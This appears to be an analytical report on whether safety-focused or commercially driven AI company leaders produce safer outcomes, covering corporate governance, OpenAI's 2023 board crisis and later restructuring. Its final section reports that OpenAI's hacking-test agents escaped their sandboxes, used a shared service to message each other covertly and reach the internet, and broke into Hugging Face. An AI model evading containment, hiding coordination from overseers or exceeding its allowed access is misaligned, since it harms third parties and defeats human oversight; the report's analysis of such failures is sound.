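# Safety-focused and commercially oriented leaders of AI companies: which produce safer results

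## What the question means and how it can be tested

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. These systems, called models, are trained on enormous amounts of data, and the newest ones write software, do research and operate computers for hours at a time. The companies' leaders give different reasons for being in the business. Dario Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because he worried about where the technology was heading. Mark Zuckerberg built Meta on social networks and advertising, and presents AI mainly as a way to improve those products and sell new ones. The expectation that a worried leader will run a safer company seems natural but needs testing.

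A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Lawmakers have needed a more exact definition. California's SB 53 covers developers of models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Anyone with the records can check whether a model passes that threshold, but the looser definition works better for comparing companies over several years because the frontier moves.

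Chief executives have the final say, or close to it, on when a model goes on sale, which determines how long testers have to look for dangerous abilities such as hacking. They also divide staff and computing power between safety research and new products. OpenAI once promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team. The 2024 essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* attributes the failure of that promise to rising costs and competition. Chief executives also decide which customers to serve, including armies, and on what terms, and whether the company's lobbyists support or fight a safety law.

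### Why the two labels overlap

VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, expressed the popular idea that knowing what motivates each AI leader helps explain his strategy, public stance and quarrels. But it is difficult to sort the leaders into safety-focused and commercial groups. Amodei, the standard example of a safety-focused executive, also founded a company with an expected stock market value of $1.5 trillion, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Leaders with more commercial reputations also issue warnings, several of which Rai collected that autumn in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not accept excessive risks to stay ahead of competitors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described recent break-ins by AI agents (models that take actions on computers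 over many steps with little human direction) as early warning shots.

The Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *Διχασμένοι οι κολοσσοί της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης για την ανάπτυξή της* that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, joined Amodei and Altman in asking for a coordinated slowdown. Zuckerberg was the exception, preferring market-led safeguards. Meanwhile, all five companies kept building. *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) is about this tension.

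Cynics see the leaders' warnings as advertising, or as a bid for rules that would shut out smaller rivals. The October 2026 essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* argues that the leaders held these fears before they had companies to promote; Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence by 2013. That is a good answer to the charge that they made up the fear, but much weaker evidence of how heavily they weigh it against revenue once they have a company.

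The labels "safety-focused" and "commercially driven" can't sort leaders into two groups, because they combine three things that are better considered separately. A leader's stated priority is whether he said safety or growth mattered most, before the outcome being judged. Control of the company is the legal and practical power to make the final decision and avoid removal. Commercial pressure is the need to satisfy investors, customers and spending commitments in order to keep operating. A sincere leader may achieve nothing without control, and may still run out of money with complete control.

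### Who can overrule a chief executive

In an ordinary company, the board of directors can remove the chief executive. Many large American companies register in Delaware, where the board manages the business or directs those who do, under Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*. State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists hiring and firing executives among the board's normal decisions. Holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove the directors, which gives them indirect control over who is chief executive.

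Directors owe the company and its stockholders duties of loyalty and care. Loyalty rules out self-dealing and breaking the law for profit, and care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that turns out badly if the directors met both duties. An ordinary board therefore has considerable room to hold back a risky product, as long as it can defend the delay as good for stockholders in the long run.

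Directors have less discretion when control of the company is for sale, because they must then seek the best price. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Twitter as an example in a November 2026 Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. He said Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public square, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties.

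A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than stockholders' returns. Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. In July 2026, a Delaware court ruled in a case about MPower Financing, a lender to international students. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation are not bound by the rule that directors must seek the best price when selling control of a company, although some milder form of court scrutiny might apply.

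This arrangement gives legal cover to a board that wants to give up revenue for safety, but it does little to compel a board that doesn't. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit, and only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. To sue, they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. For an unlisted company worth $1.5 trillion, 2% would be $30 billion. Even if stockholders sue, a decision stands if the directors were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it.

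Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) judged Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, but OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so the comparison does not distinguish the two companies. A nonprofit parent is a charity with power over a business, usually through the right to choose its directors. The charity has no owners expecting dividends, but its power may be limited in practice because the business may depend on investors and staff whom the charity cannot command.

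Special voting shares work in the opposite direction, by protecting a person. Fortune (2026) reported in February that they typically carry 10 or even 20 votes each, compared with one for an ordinary share. Supporters say this lets founders think long-term, while critics say it makes them less accountable. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, only holders of Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls those shares, so he can't be removed without his consent. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the plan gave him 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity. The investor group CII (2026) objected that he would control the election of the entire board.

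Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control 52% of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Hassabis, by contrast, is not among the board nominees in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026).

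Amodei is somewhere in between. Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects much of the board.

The table puts the five men on all three dimensions as of late 2026. The entries for commercial pressure are rough judgments.

| Leader | Stated priority | Control of the company | Commercial pressure |
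|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Safety, from before the company existed | Substantial, but shared with co-founders and a trust | High: outside investors and a stock market listing |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Safety and growth together | Limited in law: the board can dismiss him | High: very large spending on outside money |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Safety and scientific discovery | Low: he answers to Alphabet | Indirect: Alphabet pays, and wants products |
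| Elon Musk, xAI | Warnings of danger alongside rapid growth | Nearly complete | Medium: heavy costs, with SpaceX's other businesses to help |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Growth | Nearly complete | Medium: advertising pays, and investors cannot outvote him |

The entry for Zuckerberg's stated priority is based partly on his remarks at Meta's 2026 annual meeting. Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026) reported that he named four opportunities in AI: better apps and advertising, personal agents, business agents and hardware.

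### Three rival explanations

Management scholars have argued for decades about how much a company's leader matters. Before the 1980s, most of them explained what companies did by their surroundings and gave managers little role, according to the reference article *Upper Echelons Theory*. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's choices and results. They reasoned that a big decision involves more information than anyone can absorb, so executives notice some of it, take in part of what they notice, and interpret that part through their own experience and values. If a safety test gives an ambiguous result, for example, one executive might see grounds for postponing the release while another sees a flaw that engineers can fix next month, and both may be honest.

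If leaders matter in this way, companies in similar circumstances should behave differently when their leaders' priorities differ, and a company's conduct should change when its leader does. The effect should also be largest where the leader has the most managerial discretion, or freedom to act. Researchers have found that pattern elsewhere. Chief executives' characteristics affected performance more in the United States than in Japan, and top management teams' characteristics affected strategy more in the computer industry than in natural gas. On this view, Musk's and Zuckerberg's priorities should show up more clearly in their companies' records than Hassabis's priorities do in his company's.

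I would not lean on that literature too hard.

Researchers mostly measured age, schooling and career history, which are poor indicators of whether leaders fear their own product. The characteristics of whole management teams also predicted results better than those of chief executives alone. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) reviewed the field and concluded that few studies had tried to validate the idea of discretion. According to the review, growing markets, volatile demand and products that differ from one another widen a manager's options, while concentrated industries, strong competitors and suppliers, regulation and very large capital outlays narrow them. Frontier AI has nearly all of these features, so the review gives a mixed answer on how much discretion its leaders have.

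A rival explanation is that safety depends mainly on a company's structure, including who owns it, who sits on its board and whom they can legally remove. If this is right, we would expect the same leader to behave differently after the legal arrangements change, and boards or trustees to sometimes block a chief executive's plans. We would also expect safety commitments to last longer where someone other than the chief executive can enforce them.

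The remaining possibility is that competition and law override both. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* argued in 2024 that the next generation of models would need around $100 billion, and that a company could raise that much only if it looked normal to traditional investors or already belonged to a big technology company. Safety-minded laboratories would therefore drift towards ordinary corporate behaviour, whatever their culture. Anthropic has since turned to the stock market, as the argument would suggest, but it has also stayed independent, which the essay described as unlikely, and kept its unusual board.

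Leaders can also use competition to justify continuing development. According to this "race argument", a careful developer who stops alone only hands the lead to less careful ones. If competition and law determine how safely companies act, companies should grow more alike over time, promises should weaken when rivals catch up, and safety practices should improve across the industry when a law or a large customer demands it.

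These explanations can each be partly true, but they are hard to separate because founders choose their companies' structures. Anthropic's founders created the trust that now constrains them, so a good result from the trust would be evidence that structure matters and, indirectly, that the people who set it up do too. The two explanations become distinguishable later, when a leader wants something that the structure forbids.

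### What counts as a safety outcome

A safety outcome is a result that an outsider can check, as opposed to a statement of intent. The easiest kind to find is a policy. Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Policies are easy to write, and companies can usually rewrite their own. They have also become weaker evidence about leaders, because *California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework. A chief executive may comply out of concern for safety or only because the law requires it.

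Conduct, such as performing a test, delaying a release, refusing a contract or keeping a promise, is harder to fake. It is most revealing when the company has to give something up. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made the same point about Anthropic's charter, telling the Associated Press that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

People ultimately care about harms, and OpenAI's agents caused one in 2026 when they gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But serious harms are still few, luck plays a large part in them, and a company with many users has more chances to cause one. The catastrophes that most worry these leaders have not happened, so nobody can count them.

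### Where the comparison can go wrong

A leader's priority should be judged from what the leader said and did before the result it is supposed to explain, as with Amodei's warnings from 2013, and that judgment should not change when the result comes in. Otherwise, if Anthropic weakens a promise, a critic can say that Amodei never cared about safety, and if OpenAI delays a model, an admirer can say that Altman always cared about it. No result could then count against the theory that leaders matter.

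There are also too few companies. Even if each of the three dimensions could only be high or low, there would be eight combinations and only five leaders. For example, no company pairs a leader indifferent to safety with a trust like Anthropic's, so nobody can observe how the trust would affect such a leader. The five cases also aren't independent, because the companies hire each other's staff and react to each other's releases. Researchers can learn more by following one company over time, especially if its leader stayed while its structure or finances changed. Older industries also help, because they have enough firms and injuries for statistical analysis.

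Differences in disclosure can reverse the ranking. If one developer's agents cause ten incidents in a year and it publishes nine, while a rival's agents cause thirty and it publishes three, the first company looks three times as dangerous on the public record even though it had a third as many incidents. Thorough testing has the same effect, because a company that searches hard for bad behaviour finds more of it. Counts of incidents revealed by victims, regulators or courts are less prone to this distortion than counts of those a company chose to report, though they still depend on someone having looked.

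## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive and takes him back, November 2023

The clearest test so far of whether a company's structure can constrain its leader took place at OpenAI over five days in November 2023. The board, which had the power to dismiss Sam Altman and had no legal duty to investors, dismissed him. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

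Much of what outsiders know about those days comes from a lawsuit filed against OpenAI in 2024 by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and left its board in 2018. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Former colleagues of Altman testified, and the court released private messages and memos.

### A board with no duty to investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI at least as capable as people at most kinds of work), benefits all of humanity. The cost of training models soon exceeded what donors would give. Altman testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), that he and his co-founder Greg Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable investors when they needed hundreds of millions and eventually billions. OpenAI therefore restructured in 2019 so that a for-profit subsidiary could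 take investors' money. Microsoft later invested $13 billion, and the partnership gave OpenAI enough computing capacity to build its most advanced models and sell products.

The nonprofit's board still governed all of it. Three of its six members in November 2023 worked at the company: Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. None of the six came from Microsoft, and the three outsiders held no equity in OpenAI, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal.

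David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, explained to the jury that a nonprofit has no stockholders, so its directors owe their care and loyalty to its mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He added that the directors may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing that mission. McCauley said she joined the board in 2018 cautiously optimistic about a structure meant to withstand pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

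### How four directors came to act

Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony he gave in October 2025, he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession for unrelated reasons, and getting four of the six votes became possible.

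Sutskever took his complaints to the three outside directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began with the accusation that Altman consistently lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

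The directors weren't a united group of safety advocates. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her, but a few weeks later they both voted to dismiss the chief executive.

### The five days

On Thursday, 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman. They announced the dismissal on Friday, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work. They gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left, including the director of research.

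OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. This reading is defensible, since a charity devoted to safe AGI might do better to close than to build it badly, but it was a disastrous message to give executives whose staff were deciding whether to leave.

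That weekend, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei joining a call, sounding excited and raising practical obstacles. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once.

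By Sunday evening Murati was texting Altman about how to get him back. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes 78 messages they exchanged over 14 hours. Altman wrote that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had turned down an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept. At about 2:30 a.m. on Monday, Murati told him that things looked "very bad" and that the directors wanted a different chief executive in place that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the third person to run OpenAI since Friday morning.

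Nadella had offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman at Microsoft. More than 750 of them, the great majority of the company, signed a letter threatening to accept, with Murati's name first. Sutskever also signed. According to Fortune (2026), he later testified that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

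The board decided on Tuesday, 21 November, to rehire Altman and Brockman. Altman told the jury he had insisted that the old board be replaced by a stable one that "would work with me". Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Microsoft influenced both the dispute and its outcome. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* described Nadella's contacts with Altman and others at OpenAI as instrumental in both the reinstatement and the choice of new directors.

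Employees had financial reasons to want Altman back. Many held equity, and investors were preparing to buy shares from them in a sale that went through after he returned. But people also signed for other reasons. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own stake, although his lawyer would not let him say what it was worth. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she had signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many people signed mainly to protect their shares.

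### What the law firm concluded

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 and put Altman back on the board at the same time.

WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. The firm concluded that the directors' brief public statement had given their reasons accurately and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. It criticised them for acting hastily, without warning key people outside the board, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer.

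According to the summary, the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This wording falls short of clearing him, though supporters could read it that way, because boards rarely have to dismiss anyone. They decide whether they still trust the person, and WilmerHale accepted that this board was entitled to decide as it did. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

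OpenAI never released the full report, so outsiders can't see which of the complaints against Altman the lawyers checked. The directors who commissioned it also held their seats under the settlement that brought him back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it. Toner and McCauley had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable, and they repeated this in a joint response quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

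### What the trial added

Murati had put her criticisms to Altman in a memo dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal. She complained of constant panic and of pressure to change priorities and move people between projects. She also wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman's position was that it did not matter how they got there. Commercial pressure was therefore already causing friction before ChatGPT was released.

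Her videotaped deposition was harsher. She said Altman created chaos by telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. Asked whether she thought he was honest by autumn 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "Not always", The Standard reported. She nevertheless described her concerns as entirely about management. She had wanted him to remain chief executive, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for dismissing him because she feared the company would collapse, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

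One of her examples concerns OpenAI's internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Altman told Murati that the legal department considered a review unnecessary for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, the questioner asked whether Altman was telling the truth, and she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's.

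Sutskever put that story in his memo, but under questioning he could not say whether the safety board had reviewed the model, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He had taken Murati's word and had not asked Kwon. He also relied on Murati for his claim that Altman's previous employer had pushed him out for similar behaviour. She was repeating what another executive had told her, and Sutskever never spoke to that executive. He had mostly collected material from one well-placed colleague, though Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) might suggest a long investigation. He told the lawyers he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

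Murati confirmed the GPT-4 Turbo conversation under oath, so that part of the account no longer depends on Sutskever. Other witnesses reported problems that didn't come through him. Toner described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and said no single event had decided the matter. McCauley said the directors had real doubts about whether they could believe what Altman told them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* listed the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness.

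Altman denied that the board had fired him for lying. He blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, and told the jury he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that when Musk's lawyer asked if he always told the truth, Altman replied that there had surely been times in his life when he had not. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his outside investments. These accounts don't contradict Murati's, because a person who tells different people different things may well be honest with some of them.

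The verdict did not settle any of this. Musk had accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before the cut-off dates, which ran from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

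The Decoder noted that the jurors answered only the questions about timing on their verdict form and did not decide the allegations themselves. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and none of the claims concerned whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. Musk said he would appeal.

### Safety against money, or a badly handled dismissal

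A popular account is that a board devoted to safety tried to stop a commercially minded chief executive and lost to investors. Some of the evidence supports this. The outside directors had no money at stake, and most of the board was open to handing the company to Anthropic. Murati also texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

However, the directors' stated reasons concerned how Altman had behaved over several years. They did not dismiss him to stop a particular release, and WilmerHale ruled out safety and the pace of development as causes. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, had a similar impression at the time. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) includes an email he sent colleagues on the Sunday, saying that Sutskever had been increasingly at odds with Altman over a variety of issues.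 Scott sided with Altman and was reporting what he had heard, so his email is only modest support.

The GPT-4 Turbo episode shows why the two accounts are hard to separate fully. Directors who meet a few times a year learn about safety reviews mainly from the people they supervise. If they can't believe the chief executive, they can't tell whether the reviews are happening, even if every model so far has turned out harmless. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and misled colleagues about it. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model proved safe. The directors could therefore have acted over concerns about honesty and still have had safety in mind. That is probably the fairest reading of their motives, though it is much less dramatic than the popular account.

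The directors also made mistakes that had little to do with money. In his memo, Sutskever suggested people they might talk to, but he did not recall discussing this with the others. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. In their public statement, the directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but gave no examples, so employees had to decide whether to back a leader they knew without being able to check the accusation.

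The choice of successor was worse. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors seem to have assumed that she would support the decision. But according to Toner, she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner criticised her harshly, saying that Murati never told her own team how far her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal, and that she was waiting to see which way the wind would blow without realising that "she was the wind". Murati answered that the directors owed everyone a better explanation. Both complaints may be justified, but the directors could have found out before Friday whether she would support them.

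The directors had a reason not to prepare the staff, a successor and Microsoft beforehand. Doing so would have meant telling many people, several of them close to Altman, and Sutskever believed that Altman would stop the effort to remove him if he heard of it. Secrecy allowed the directors to win the vote, but it also left them without allies the next morning.

The account of a badly handled dismissal better explains why the board acted, and it partly explains why the board failed. Money explains why the failure was so complete. Most companies can survive a clumsy dismissal because employees complain but keep working for whoever is in charge. OpenAI's employees could leave together and join their old boss at Microsoft, which already supplied their computers. Nobody can know whether a full explanation and a willing successor would have been enough to keep them.

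### Why the legal power was not enough

The directors had legal control of OpenAI. They could choose its chief executive and refuse to resign, but they could not make anyone work there, and Microsoft supplied the computing and much of the money. The threats also reinforced one another. Employees could credibly threaten to leave because Nadella had promised them jobs, and Nadella could risk opposing the board because the people who made OpenAI valuable seemed ready to join him. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of an almost empty company while Altman did the same work at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above him.

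That prospect undermined the safety case for holding out. Toner could argue that OpenAI's destruction would serve the mission, but closing the company would have moved most of the research elsewhere without stopping it. Campbell shared Toner's worry but reached the opposite conclusion.

Altman has described the problem in similar terms. On a podcast that Musk's lawyers brought up at trial, he said the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work". He called this a kind of governance failure. California Insider reported that he later clarified on the stand that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. This is accurate, but the board was exercising its legal powers even when it gave in, so the formal steps reveal little about how much control it had.

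The episode shows that a chief executive can have more control of a company than its legal documents suggest. Altman held no special voting shares and the board had voted him out, yet he could set conditions for who would supervise him next. Anthropic's trustees could face the same difficulty if they elected directors who dismissed Amodei and the staff preferred to follow him. A board can therefore make a dismissal last only if it can keep the company running afterward, which requires a successor the staff will accept and suppliers and investors who will stay.

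## OpenAI after the reinstatement: growth, restructuring and the agent incidents of 2026

After November 2023, Sam Altman ran OpenAI with a board he expected to cooperate with him and a staff that had threatened to leave with him. The directors could still dismiss him, but the previous attempt had ended with his reinstatement and the departure of most of the directors who voted for it. OpenAI's safety decisions after that point are better evidence of what its leaders wanted, and of the commercial pressure on them, than its decisions while the board and the chief executive distrusted each other.

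### The superalignment team

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would spend four years looking for ways to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, another senior researcher. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date. OpenAI kept buying more, so this was less than a fifth of what it would eventually have, but the amount was definite enough for staff to tell whether they were getting it.

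People familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team told Fortune in May 2024 that the company's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power, and that the team never came close to getting the share it was promised. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned that month. OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

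Leike explained his reasons on X. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

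OpenAI set the 20% figure itself, so Leike's complaint doesn't depend on his own view of how much computing power was enough, even though heads of research teams nearly always want more and he was about to work for a competitor. Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI's leaders decided that his team would go without. Nobody outside the company could hold them to the promise.

### The 2025 restructuring

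Outsiders with power did influence OpenAI's next big change, a restructuring meant to make the company more attractive to investors. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company to change the plan, and in October 2025 they allowed a version that kept the nonprofit in charge.

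The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. The foundation also owns a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them, so its power does not depend on the size of its stake.

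The attorneys general also secured safety terms, which the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out. Unlike directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the main power to enforce this. It oversees how the company develops and releases models, and a contract effectively lets it approve or reject the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

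On paper, this arrangement is strong, and it gives the attorneys general a continuing role they lacked in 2023. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and a California court can settle disputes over the agreement. These terms would make it harder for a future chief executive to negotiate away the nonprofit's powers in a crisis.

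But the terms do nothing about the board's practical weakness in November 2023, which was that the staff could leave. The foundation's directors oversee the company, yet all of them except Kolter still sat on the company's own board in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a review by two advocacy groups that had criticised the restructuring. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the foundation. The reviewers found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help the committee, whose members are all part-time.

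Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. This was a fair description of the period after Altman's return, though the 2023 board had tried to impose those values.

### Who can overrule the safety advisers

The committee is the second layer of review. The first is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of OpenAI. It uses the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to assess what new models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate.

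Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the advisory group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, though the committee can overrule Altman. This gives the chief executive considerable control in routine cases, because part-time directors are unlikely to step in unless somebody tells them there was a disagreement.

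The group's role may also have less legal protection than it seems. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new rules in California and the European Union. OpenAI can face penalties in California for failing to follow it. Not For Private Gain found that this framework leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer framework also applies mainly to models that customers use, whereas the older one also covers models used inside the company, a difference that became important within two months.

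### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could hack. It gave agents a set of difficult exercises called ExploitGym and ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. It had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

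Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release. The agents had found that they could use a shared service, which supplied software to the sandboxes, to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to notice. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | How it responded |
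|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
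| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, connected its agents to the break-in |

The agents were back on the internet one day after testing resumed. They entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and continued the intrusion until 13 July. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours, so a team that needed a day or two to interpret an alert would have responded too late.

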